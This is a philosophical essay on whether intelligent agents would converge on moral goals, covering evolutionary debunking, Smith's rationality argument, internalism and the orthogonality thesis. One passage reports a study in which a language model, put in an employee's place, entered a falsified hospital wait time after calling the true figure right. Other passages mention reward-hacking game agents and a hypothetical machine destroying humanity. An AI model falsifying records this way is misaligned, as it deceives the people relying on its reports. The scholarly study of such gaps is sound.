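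Even if survival is good, Enoch's explanation gives little support to Knowledge. Selection gave the sibling-killers the belief that their own survival is good, which Enoch would say is true. It also gave them the belief that they must kill their siblings, because both beliefs helped them survive. If they reflect, they may see that a sibling's survival is good in the same way as their own. But selection did nothing to encourage that step, and the explanation does not show that they would take it.

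Wielenberg's version is more promising here. A sibling-killer who thinks she has rights because of her mental capacities can notice that her brother has the same capacities, and consistency then requires her to grant him rights too. But she can avoid this conclusion if she thinks rights belong to whoever wins the fight.

Natural selection does not always favour a belief in the value of one's own survival. Street describes creatures like social insects that would see their survival as good only to the extent that it helped the community. The sand-counter has no ancestors, so Enoch's explanation does not apply to it unless its engineers gave it suitable starting points.

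### The comparison with mathematics

Agents with different origins would presumably agree that there is no largest prime number. But numbers do not seem to cause anything, so explaining how we form true beliefs about them is as hard as explaining how we form true moral beliefs. Philosophers call this problem the Benacerraf–Field challenge. If we can trust our mathematical beliefs without solving it, perhaps we can trust our moral beliefs too.

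One proposed difference between mathematical and moral beliefs is that mathematical beliefs are useful only because they are true. If someone sees one lion go behind a bush and a second lion go behind another, believing that there are two lions helps that person survive. On this view, we cannot explain why the belief helps without assuming that one and one make two, but we can explain why caring for children helps without assuming that it is right. Justin Clarke-Doane has replied that the explanation needs only a fact about lions, which we can state in logic without mentioning numbers. Evolution may therefore give us no better reason to believe that numbers exist than to believe that objective duties do.

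Miscounting predators such as lions is dangerous on every planet, which explains why very different creatures would learn to count in the same way. Whether a feeling of duty helps or harms a creature depends much more on how it lives. Among the creatures living in burrows, for example, selection worked against those that spared their siblings.

Clarke-Doane also argues, in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), that mathematics may be plural. The usual axioms about sets do not settle whether there is an infinite size between the size of the set of whole numbers and that of the set of points on a line. Mathematicians can add an axiom that says there is or one that says there isn't, and neither choice introduces a contradiction. A pluralist holds that both resulting theories are true, each of its own universe of sets. On this view, aliens who chose the other axiom would not be mistaken, and arriving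 at a true theory would not take luck, because any consistent theory would be true.

A realist could try the same thing in ethics, by proposing that one set of moral facts forbids killing siblings, another requires it, and each species knows its own. But a mathematician can use both set theories at different times, while someone deciding whether to kill her brother has to either kill him or spare him. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane argues that knowing the facts about what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, two species could know all the moral facts of both kinds and still act in opposite ways.

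Thomas Scanlon's realism similarly holds that truth in each domain depends on that domain's standards. *Reason monolithism* (2023) concludes that Scanlon avoids Street's original dilemma, because his view does not require natural selection to have tracked anything, but faces another version of it.

### Moral aliens

Philosophers call beings "moral aliens" if they disagree with us radically about morality without being obviously incoherent or unreasonable by their own standards. The sibling-killers would be moral aliens if they still held their view after ideal reflection. Realists usually say we should keep our moral beliefs when we meet such beings. But realists think at most one side is right, and neither side seems better placed to judge which. When two equally good accountants get different totals, each should become less confident. By the same reasoning, it seems we should suspend judgement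 about whether killing siblings is wrong.

One reply is that we have no reason to regard the aliens as equally good judges. We trust the other accountant because we know she usually gets her sums right. We could check the aliens' record in logic or physics in the same way, but skill in those subjects would not show that they were reliable about moral questions such as killing. To check their record in ethics, we would have to look at their moral judgements, and we think many of these are terrible.

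This seems a good reason to keep our beliefs when we meet the aliens, but they can say the same about us. After full reflection, both sides would keep their beliefs, and at least one would be wrong. A realist who defends our confidence in this way therefore accepts that agents in ideal conditions can miss the moral truth. To save Knowledge, she would have to say that moral aliens are impossible, and that the sibling-killers would change their minds before they finished reflecting. Our right to keep our own beliefs doesn't support that prediction.

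### Real conflict and different subjects

All this assumes that the sibling-killers really disagree with us. As with the alien's "good", the word we translate as "wrong" may mean something else in their language.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this idea with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They imagined two planets that are very similar, except that different properties govern how people use moral words. In one version, people on the first planet blame anyone who fails to produce as much pleasure as possible, and people on the second blame anyone who acts in a way that could not be a general law. Richard Boyd's theory of meaning seems to imply that their moral words refer to different properties, so the two peoples would not really disagree when one calls an act right and the other calls it wrong. Horgan and Timmons thought this was clearly the wrong result, because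 the two peoples seem to disagree about what is right.

Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, has no firm intuition that communities that apply their moral words to very different things disagree, and sees an advantage in saying that they don't. The argument that compares our moral beliefs to a lottery ticket works only if the beliefs on the other tickets contradict ours. Dogramaci considers theories of meaning on which, within limits, we should interpret people so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true. On such a theory, these communities have different moral concepts. An Aztec who approved of cutting out a victim's heart and an Egyptian who disapproved could both have been speaking the truth, because they were using different concepts of what is permissible.

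Dogramaci's view differs from relativism. A relativist may say that the sibling-killers have no reason to stop, because their own moral code approves of the killing. On Dogramaci's view, the killing is wrong in our sense of the word, whatever the killers think. When they call it "right" in their own language, they aren't denying that.

Robert Williams argues that people can share a moral concept even if they apply it to different things, as long as it plays the same part in their thinking. For example, if judging an act "wrong" leads directly to blaming whoever did it, then the word means the same for us as for the sibling-killers, who blame anyone who spares a brother. In that case they disagree with us, and the lottery applies again. Dogramaci replies that Williams's argument requires the mistaken side to have reached its view responsibly, after weighing the evidence, and that real people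 rarely form moral beliefs that way. This may be true of people, but the sibling-killers have weighed everything for a very long time. Whether they could responsibly reach a false view depends on what counts as evidence in ethics, which Dogramaci leaves open.

Even if Dogramaci is right about the concepts, it may still be a matter of luck which concepts we get. Dogramaci accepts that there is no further question about which concepts are right, because we can only ask it using "right" in our own sense. Critics have called this answer complacent. Suppose a traveller lives among the sibling-killers until she has mastered both languages. She knows that killing her brother is wrong in our sense and right in theirs, and has no false beliefs about either. She must still ask which norms to act on, as Clarke-Doane points out about a visitor to Moral Twin Earth.

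On Dogramaci's view, both species would hold true moral beliefs after full reflection, and one would go on killing siblings. Each would know its own moral truths, so Knowledge would survive in a sense, but they would not converge on what to do. Klenk, in *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, considers whether moral language evolved to help people cooperate, and whether many apparent moral disagreements are really disputes about how to use words. If so, the two species might settle on a common use of "wrong" because they needed to live together, without either discovering that it had been mistaken about siblings.

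## Whether full rationality gives all agents the same desires

A sibling-killer who knew every moral truth, in both her sense of "moral" and ours, would still have to decide whether to kill her brother. But if a fully rational creature wouldn't want to kill him, her desire to do so would show that her reasoning was flawed, and she wouldn't need to discover anything about value in order to stop. Michael Smith argued for a view of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Thirty years later he still accepts much of the book, but thinks its argument for shared desires failed and has tried to replace it.

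### What a fully rational self would want

Smith (2023) explains in *The Refined Moral Problem* that the moral problem comes from three claims that are hard to hold together. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts. The second is that people who judge an act right are normally motivated to do it. The third, which Hume held, is that motivation requires both a belief and a separate desire. If a moral judgement is just a belief, it is unclear where the desire comes from. Smith's answer was that the belief is about desires. To think an act right is, roughly, to think that we would all want to do it if we were fully rational. A woman who thinks this about keeping a promise, but has no desire to keep it, lacks a desire she believes she would have if she were fully rational.

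This answer relies on an account of what Smith calls normative reasons, the reasons that justify actions. On that account, people have a normative reason to do whatever their fully rational selves would want them to do, which may differ from what those selves would do. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines a man who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, and who would do better in the long run to eat an apple than a chocolate. His rational self would eat the apple without difficulty. But if the man could resist the chocolate only by causing himself a lot of pain, his rational self might advise him to eat it.

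Smith took most of his conditions for full rationality from Bernard Williams: a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. He added that the agent must not have something like depression, and that its desires must be as coherent and unified as possible. None of these conditions specifies what a rational agent has to want. Hubin (1999) notes in *Converging on values* that building the right desires into the definition would be too easy to be worth doing.

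Williams thought that reasons depend on the desires an agent starts with, so that two fully rational people might have quite different ones. Smith gave two arguments against this. If reasons were relative to persons, people who argued about whether there was a reason to do something might not be disagreeing at all, because one would mean a reason-for-her and the other a reason-for-him. Smith also thought that the desires a person starts with are arbitrary, and that something so arbitrary could not justify anything. He concluded that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires.

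"All agents" has to mean every possible agent. If everyone who actually exists wanted only that there be as much pleasure as possible, a different population might still have agreed on something else, so their agreement would be as arbitrary as one person's whim. Smith therefore needed the alien, the sand-counter and the sibling-killers to converge too. If they would not, on his account there are no normative reasons and all talk of moral obligation rests on a mistake, as Mackie concluded.

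### How coherence might bring desires together

Smith expected agreement to come from what he called systematic justification. People test a desire by asking whether it fits with their other desires and their views about what is desirable, and they drop it or acquire new ones until the whole set is coherent. The method comes from John Rawls, who used it for moral beliefs and called the result reflective equilibrium.

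Hubin gives an example that favors Smith's view. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. When they try to make their desires more general, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so both come to want everyone to flourish. Neither has learned a new fact about strangers, and neither wants strangers to flourish as a means to something else. If reasoning can produce new final goals in this way, perhaps enough reasoning would give everyone the same final goals.

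Fully rational agents can have the same desires despite ordinary differences of taste. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the wine bar. Beer drinkers and wine drinkers can therefore want the same thing for anyone in a given situation, as long as that person's tastes count as part of the situation.

Sobel thinks this allowance for taste is ingenious but doesn't go far enough. He borrows a distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty is instead an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he would enjoy it. Fully rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all their ideals, including personal ones such as wanting to dress fashionably even if one stopped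 caring about fashion. A sand-counter that wanted to go on counting even if it lost interest in sand would have such an ideal, and treating sand as a matter of taste would not bring it into agreement with anyone.

### Whether reasons need agreement, and whether coherence would produce it

Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. When two people argue about whether a third has a reason to take a job, on Williams's view they are both arguing about what she would want if she deliberated properly. There is a fact about that, just as there is a fact about what red wine does to the body. As for arbitrariness, Sobel prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla and could rationally have had the opposite preference, but he still seems to have a reason to choose chocolate. If Smith were right, discovering a rational alien with different desires would mean that nobody had a reason to avoid pain,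 which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

Someone could reject Smith's claim about what reasons require and still predict that rational agents would end up wanting the same things. Only the prediction matters to the argument for shared goals. The evidence for it is past moral agreement among people who already had much in common, and Sobel thinks this evidence is weak. Hubin disputes the mechanism that is supposed to make rational agents' desires converge.

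Coherence is a relation among the desires an agent already has, so what an agent ends up wanting depends on what it wanted at the start. Hubin compares two people, one who wants others to flourish and one who wants them to suffer and die, each for its own sake. He sees no reason to think their desires would converge, even if both people knew all the facts and made their desires as unified as they could. He grants that facts can change even what people want for its own sake. A man who loves dangerous sports may lose the desire to do them when he learns how much they frighten his family. But he loses it because he also cares about his family, and the same fact might lead a man who enjoyed frightening his family to take up a dangerous sport.

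Reflection might even push people further apart. Two people who differ slightly over income tax could each follow their principles until one wanted a radically equal society and the other wanted no interference with markets. Hubin adds that the same desires can often be unified in more than one way. The woman who cares about her friends, for instance, could drop the distinction between friends and strangers or adopt a principle of loyalty to those close to her. Either would make her desires more general. So two agents could start with the same desires, make no mistakes, and end up with different ones.

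Desires are not obviously better for being unified. Hubin imagines wanting strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make these desires more unified by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake he would be correcting.

Smith now accepts an objection very close to Hubin's. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist Thomas Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds seemingly good grounds for rejecting them, and arrives at a coherent set of moral beliefs and matching desires. If ideal reasoners are to agree, at least one of the two must have started from bad premises. But Smith cannot define bad premises as those that lead away from what is desirable, because he defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners would all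 want. In 1994 he had tried to disqualify some reasoners for groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He admits that he never managed to define these faults without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

### The criminal and the emperor

Gilbert Harman gives the example of a successful criminal who belongs to an organisation and sees no reason not to rob or injure people outside it. As *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* describes him, he has overlooked no evidence or argument, makes no errors in reasoning and isn't weak-willed. If he is fully rational and still wants to steal, fully rational agents do not all want the same things.

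A defender of Smith's early view has to show that it is irrational for the criminal to care only about members of his organisation. If he cares when a colleague breaks an arm, he can hardly deny that a stranger's broken arm hurts as much. But he can answer that he cares about his colleagues because they are loyal to him, which is a general principle and unifies his desires fairly well. Smith replied in 1994 that the criminal was arrogant, because he stuck to his opinion about what he had reason to do even though almost everyone disagreed. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate, because a criminal could listen carefully to other people and often change his mind, and still hear nothing that made him care about outsiders.

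Gibbard's coherent Caligula is harder to fault because his desire for suffering is perfectly general. It covers friends, strangers and, if he is consistent, himself, so making his desires more unified would only make him worse. A defender of convergence has to say that wanting suffering for its own sake is irrational, however well the desire fits with everything else he wants. If the explanation is that Caligula fails to see how bad suffering is, then it appeals to knowledge of value, and the argument from rationality is no longer independent of the Knowledge premise.

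Sharon Street takes the opposite view, that what matters is contingent. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Street, 2009) calls characters like these "ideally coherent eccentrics". On her view, an agent's reasons depend on the values it starts with, so if Caligula really is coherent, he has reason to torture people. This result is unpleasant, but other people can still have excellent reasons to lock him up.

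### Desires that come with being an agent

Someone who wants to show that Caligula is irrational, without claiming that he has missed some truth, might look for something Caligula must want in order to be an agent at all. Constitutivism is the view that norms for action come from what it is to be an agent, much as someone must follow certain rules to be playing chess.

Christine Korsgaard argues that to act, and not merely be moved by impulses, people have to make themselves into unified agents. They do this by acting on principles they could will everyone to follow, which Korsgaard thinks commits them to valuing humanity in everyone. Alan Gewirth starts from the fact that anyone with a purpose needs freedom and some level of well-being to pursue it. He concludes that agents must claim a right to these things for themselves and, to be consistent, grant the same right to every other agent.

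Caligula can accept much of this, including that his victims need their freedom for exactly the same reason he needs his. It is less clear why consistency should make him *want* them to have it. A chess player can know that her opponent needs a queen as much as she does and still, without inconsistency, want to capture it.

Smith's new argument is meant to fill this gap. He developed it over several years, and *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) bases a whole approach to ethics on it. It goes roughly as follows.

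1. An agent is a being with the capacity to find out what the world is like and to satisfy its desires.
2. Being an agent comes with a standard, as being a parasite does. The best parasites are the most successful at living off their hosts, and the best agents are the most successful at knowing the world and satisfying their desires.
3. An ideal agent has these capacities to the greatest possible degree and has them robustly, meaning that it would keep and use them even if circumstances were somewhat different.
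4. Any agent has reason to do what its ideal counterpart would want it to do.
5. An agent's capacities are not robust if they depend on what its earlier self, or anyone else, just happens to want.
6. So ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, and all of them must want every agent to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

The fifth step begins with a single agent over time. In his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith imagines an agent that wants to believe that grass is red. It cannot both satisfy this desire and know what colour grass is, so an ideal agent needs a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge. Similarly, an agent might want something today that would ruin its ability to get what it wants tomorrow. An agent that avoids this only because it happens to have no such desire is lucky, so an ideal agent must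 care about its future capacities and have enough self-control to protect them when this concern fails. Self-control might work differently in different beings. Smith suggests that a human might resist unhealthy food by picturing his mother's disappointed face, which would not help an extraterrestrial that never had a mother.

Smith then points to a "striking symmetry": I am at the mercy of other people in much the same way that my later self is at the mercy of my present self. Other people can deceive me, injure me or fail to help me when I am too young to look after myself. An agent could be safe because its neighbours happened to want compatible things, because it was strong enough to dominate them, or because it lived too far away for them to reach, but it would be in danger as soon as that changed. It would be much safer among agents who wanted to help it and not interfere with it, and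 who had the self-control to act that way even when they lacked the desire.

Smith derives two moral principles from the two desires that all ideal agents share. The first is that everyone ought to help, and the second is that everyone ought not to interfere. Helping means making sure that agents have the capacities to know the world and satisfy their desires. Not interfering means leaving them to use those capacities, unless they would use them to interfere with someone else. Infants and many animals count as agents who can be helped or interfered with, but only beings that understand what they are doing have the duties. Torture is a clear case of interference because extreme pain can leave its victim unable to act. A very faint pain is not interference, and some pains in between have no definite classification.

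Smith also has a third principle, which he does not consider moral, that everyone ought to do whatever they want. It can conflict with the other two, and the right balance is whichever comes closest to how things would be if everyone were ideal. Smith admits this is vague. He thinks further argument may make it more definite, and that communities may have to settle the rest by adopting rules.

If the derivation works, Caligula and the criminal both lack desires that they would have if they were fully rational, even if their existing desires are coherent. But Smith acknowledges that the derivation produces much less agreement than he promised in 1994. Beyond the two shared desires, ideal agents may want whatever they like and live very differently. An ideal sand-counter would help other agents and not interfere with them, but could spend the rest of its time counting sand on the beach at Boracay.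 It would share some but not all of the alien's final goals, so it would still have a reason to care whether it or the alien survived.

The step from one agent over time to many agents looks doubtful. My goodwill protects my neighbours, but I need their goodwill to protect me from them. Smith makes the goodwill mutual by requiring that an ideal agent live among other ideal agents, so that whatever I need them to want, I must want too. It is not obvious why being a good agent should include having good neighbours. The comparison with time does not settle this, because my neighbour and I are two agents. My present concern for my future also protects my later self rather than my present one, but both selves belong to one agent, and a standard for judging that agent can reasonably cover its whole life. Smith would rightly say that I am still vulnerable to my neighbour, but that is a reason for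 me to want my neighbour to be ideal.

Smith also argues that his theory is better than one like Williams's because the ideal agent in Smith's theory keeps its capacities more robustly. He leaves open whether some third conception of an ideal agent might be better still.

### Why be an ideal agent?

Even if the derivation succeeds, Caligula might not care. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who is untroubled to hear that a creature without certain aims is not an agent. He is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks those aims. To persuade him, the constitutivist would have to show that he has a reason to be an agent. That reason could not come from the nature of agency, so agency cannot be the source of all reasons.

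A common reply is that nobody can opt out of agency, because asking whether to be an agent is already something that agents do. Smith starts from a similar idea. Anyone who wonders what can be known by reflection alone wants to find out and believes that thinking will help, and acting on such a desire and belief makes them an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that people have greatly overestimated Enoch's objection, but also that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent.

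That last reply seems fair, since parents can have duties to their children without having had any duty to become parents. But Smith's argument faces another version of the question, in which the sand-counter accepts that it is an agent. It can agree that an ideal agent would help others and still prefer to be an excellent sand-counter and a mediocre agent. Even if it cannot stop being an agent, it need not care about being a good one, just as a man who cannot help being tall need not want to be the ideal height for basketball.

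Smith can answer that the sand-counter has a reason to help whether or not it cares, and that it can be criticized if it doesn't. He may be right, but the argument for shared goals also has to explain why such an agent would come to want something other than counting sand. The sand-counter will have some of the goals Smith argues for, but only instrumentally. It will want to keep its own capacities so that it can go on counting, and it may help others so that they will help it.

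### A parent's special reasons

Smith's early account has a further difficulty even if every rational agent cares about the right things. In *The Moral Problem*, he describes a father on a beach who can save either two drowning strangers or his own child, and saves his child. Smith accepted that "it's my child" could be a genuine reason for the father but not for everyone. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that ideal desires converge.

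Suppose two parents arrive at the beach, each with a child in the water, and there is only one life preserver. Each parent seems to have a special reason to save their own child. But if it is equally desirable for either child to live, neither parent seems to have such a reason, and if it is more desirable for one child to live, the other child's parent has none. Smith could say that reflection would rid the parents of this bias, but that would imply that the fact that a child is theirs was never a real reason to save that child.

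Smith later allowed what is desirable to differ from person to person, so that each parent could rightly prefer a different outcome. Howard doubts that this kind of desirability can give anyone a reason to act. His own solution starts from the fact that a desire depends on how a person thinks of its object, so someone can want to meet Superman without wanting to meet Clark Kent. Similarly, a mother's aim that *my* child live differs from one that picks out the same child by name, even though the same rescue would achieve both. Howard thinks the first aim is especially worth having, from everyone's point of view. But only the mother can adopt it, because it contains her thought "my child", and the other parent has an equally good aim that she cannot adopt.

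If this works, ideal agents can agree completely about which aims are good and still have different aims. The two parents on the beach would agree that both of their aims are worthwhile, and each would still reach for the life preserver.

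## Whether knowing what is good moves an agent to pursue it

Suppose that after a million years of reflection, the sand-counter correctly concludes that relieving pain is worth more than counting sand, and could teach ethics better than any human philosopher. If the Motivation premise is true, it will stop counting. But people often believe that something is good without doing much about it, and a machine that had only ever wanted a correct count might treat the badness of pain as one more fact about the universe and keep counting.

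### How strongly a moral judgement has to motivate

Internalism about moral judgement is the view that judging something good necessarily brings some motivation to pursue it. Externalists deny this, and both sides have to explain why people's motives usually follow their moral judgements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We expect Jones to stop protesting. An internalist can explain this by her change of judgement alone, while an externalist adds a desire that Jones already had, such as the desire to do what is right. David Brink, an externalist, points out that if sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology, moral judgements could move most people without a necessary connection between judgement and motive.

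The two views therefore predict much the same behaviour in humans, but not in other minds. If people act on their moral judgements because they feel sympathy, aliens without sympathy could make the same judgements and ignore them.

Internalists also disagree about how strong the motivation has to be. Plato, as Mackie reads him, thought that knowledge of the Good overrules every contrary inclination. Contemporary philosophers reject this, and internalists now usually hold the weaker view that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh and depression or weakness of will can defeat.

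If weak internalism is true, and the alien and the machine at the outpost both discover that pain is bad, each will want there to be less pain. But the alien also wants its offspring to flourish, and the machine wants to count sand. They share the same moral beliefs but only some of their goals, so each still has a reason to want to be the survivor.

The shared goal might matter more if the agents were very rich. Forethought considers the argument that self-interested desires are usually easier to satisfy than moral ones, so agents with enormous resources and even a weak desire to do good would spend almost everything on doing good. Suppose the alien values its comfort at 100 times the natural logarithm of what it spends on comfort, and values each unit spent on relieving pain at 1. It will spend its first 100 units on comfort and the rest on relieving pain.

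But this works only if the competing desire weakens as the agent satisfies it. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible wants the billionth as much as the first. If it would rather make one more paperclip than use the same resources to relieve pain, it will never use any resources to relieve pain. Human behaviour is not very encouraging either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of the income their wealth could earn.

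### The amoralist

The usual test case is the amoralist, someone who seems to make sincere moral judgements but is completely unmoved by them. As Bromwich (2013) notes, externalists point to psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples. Internalists reply that amoralists are either irrational or don't mean what they say. A criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence, for example, may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong" and mean only that other people call it wrong.

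That reply doesn't fit every case. A woman might think she ought to help the sick and poor, and do so for 20 years, then decide she has done enough and lose all motivation to continue, though she still thinks she ought to. She seems sincere, and she need not be depressed. Some internalists now say that a moral judgement need only be connected to other moral judgements that do motivate, such as the woman's own earlier ones. This may be true, but it doesn't support the Motivation premise, because the woman has stopped helping.

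Internalism also predicts less about behaviour than it seems to. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, imagines a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitating, turns all humans into paperclips. Even the strong view that nobody can judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it allows for such a machine. It implies only that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung finds "not comforting".

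The internalist can therefore protect the Motivation premise by saying that the indifferent sand-counter does not really know that pain is bad. But this makes the Knowledge premise harder to defend, because the sand-counter had all the facts, made no errors and reflected for a million years. If it still lacks moral knowledge, ideal conditions are not enough to produce such knowledge.

Evidence from real cases is disputed in the same way. The philosopher Adina Roskies described patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, who reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act on their answers. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged things, which Roskies took as a sign that they had no motivation. Critics reply that the patients may lack moral concepts, or may be motivated after all.

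Language models can also judge one action right and take another. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave models 248 scenarios, asking in one session which option was right and in another what the model would do. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. The hospital will receive a bonus, which pays for Dana's job, if the figure is below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 trials when the prompt put it in Dana's place. The model acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's checks.

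Only one of the two models that started from the same pretrained network showed this gap, so later training seems to determine whether a model acts on its moral answers. However, the models could reason before judging but had to act at once, and the gap shrank when they reasoned about the stakes before acting. It might shrink further in ideal conditions, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such gaps widen sharply when models work as autonomous agents. An internalist can still say that the models never made a moral judgement.

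### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The orthogonality thesis is that almost every point on it represents a possible agent. But a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire supports the thesis. A common argument for that view is that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them. If the sand-counter believes it has counted every grain and then finds another beach, it should give up that belief, but the discovery is no objection to its desire to count sand. More generally, learning about the world corrects an agent's beliefs without obviously giving it a reason to change its desires. Economists and philosophers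 often build the same separation into their models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that classical decision theory simply assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values.

Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, in any of three ways:

- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs led it to want.
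- An agent might become as intelligent as you like without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs and desires, and still make it pursue any goal they chose.

He allows that there may be objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. But his thesis concerns only skill at reaching goals, because he wants to predict what powerful systems will do. A machine could have that skill but lack some other ability that full rationality or moral understanding requires.

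*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large part of Bostrom's graph must be empty. That follows if high intelligence brings a grasp of moral truths. If grasping them takes a separate ability, the graph can be full, but the argument for shared goals also weakens, because more facts and more time to reflect would not give the sand-counter an ability its engineers left out.

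Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He prefers the term "efficiency" to "intelligence". It sounds plausible, he says, that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task.

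Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking something like it to design a machine that could exist and would pursue a goal *G*, such as making paperclips. If it would succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies this has to say that no efficient machine could pursue *G*, and that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive. The incentive could be a threat from a powerful, truthful being that also promises never to switch the machine on, so the builders have no moral objection.

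He also imagines an Oracle, a machine that accurately predicts the results of any action. Someone could connect it to a simpler machine that has the goal *G*, queries the Oracle about each possible action, and takes whichever one produces the most *G*. The combined system would pursue *G* with superhuman skill. The Oracle might also know every moral truth, but the simpler machine would never query it about them. An internalist could answer that the combined system does not know those truths in the required sense, but the system would still act the same way.

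Armstrong's examples make it hard to believe that intelligence alone would give every machine the same goal. They do not refute moral realism, which he deliberately leaves aside, or settle whether intelligence would usually lead machines to the same goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the move from claiming that intelligent machines with bad goals are possible to claiming that they are likely. Under the Motivation premise, whoever knows the objective values pursues them, so one possible exception would refute it. A weaker premise about most agents could still be true.

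### Arguing from realism to moral machines

The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues for something like this modest version:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. So they tend to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a very good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
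5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which will probably be true.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

The third step does not follow from the second. An agent can know more about most things without knowing more about morality, as seems true of the sibling-killers. But the argument depends most on the fourth step, and a note to the post concedes that a strong externalist could reject it. The note's weaker defence is that moral beliefs give sufficiently rational agents *some* motivation, which other motives could outweigh. This would not guarantee that such agents were moral, as the note also says, and we could not call it likely without knowing what else they wanted.

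A commenter on the post adds that an agent could believe an act is wrong under an objectively privileged system and still be far from believing that the act is wrong. Even an agent that held the second belief, the commenter says, could be far from refusing to do the act. A machine could store the first belief as it stores the boiling point of water. Armstrong observes that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die. Even if the missile had a detailed model of the people below, its builders would still have to connect that model to the trigger.

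Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, is about 50% confident in the thesis. The post starts from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care. Similarly, the post argues, a machine vastly more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism about an 85% chance. If the thesis could be false only because realism is true, these figures imply that such a machine would have roughly a 59% chance of finding the moral truth and acting on it, given realism.

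This argument needs the premise that good enough reasoning corrects goals as well as beliefs. But Parfit's man has no false beliefs, so becoming better at prediction and planning would not correct his goals. Bentham's Bulldog replies that skill at reaching goals is only one part of a general ability to reason, and that a machine able to take over the world would have to understand mathematics, so it would be odd if its reasoning did not extend to ethics. This is a fair point in favour of the Knowledge premise, but it does not show that the machine would care about what is good, since it could study ethics only to learn how to manipulate people who do care.

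But people do seem to change their final goals by reflecting. Dung suggests that their most basic goals may be more like the drives for food and oxygen, which people don't give up because of philosophical arguments. Most advanced AI systems also learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which designers choose what to reward and the system becomes better at obtaining it. Designers have trained very capable systems on pointless rewards, and some of these systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether designers could use such a wide range of rewards to train a machine that could do almost anything. If they could not, a system's abilities would limit which goals it could have, whether or not moral realism is true.

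### What has to hold together

Häggström names the three claims in the Moral Realism Tall Order after the philosophical positions of realism, cognitivism and internalism. A machine is bound to act morally only if all three hold. He uses the last two terms in unusual senses. "Cognitivism" usually means that moral judgements can be true or false, but Häggström uses it to mean that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the true morality. He uses "internalism" to mean that this knowledge compels such an agent to act on it, which is close to Plato's view and much stronger than the internalism most philosophers now discuss.

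Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% internalism and 45% externalism. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would favour both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is presumably smaller. Even most of those who favour both would not say that moral knowledge compels anyone to act on it.

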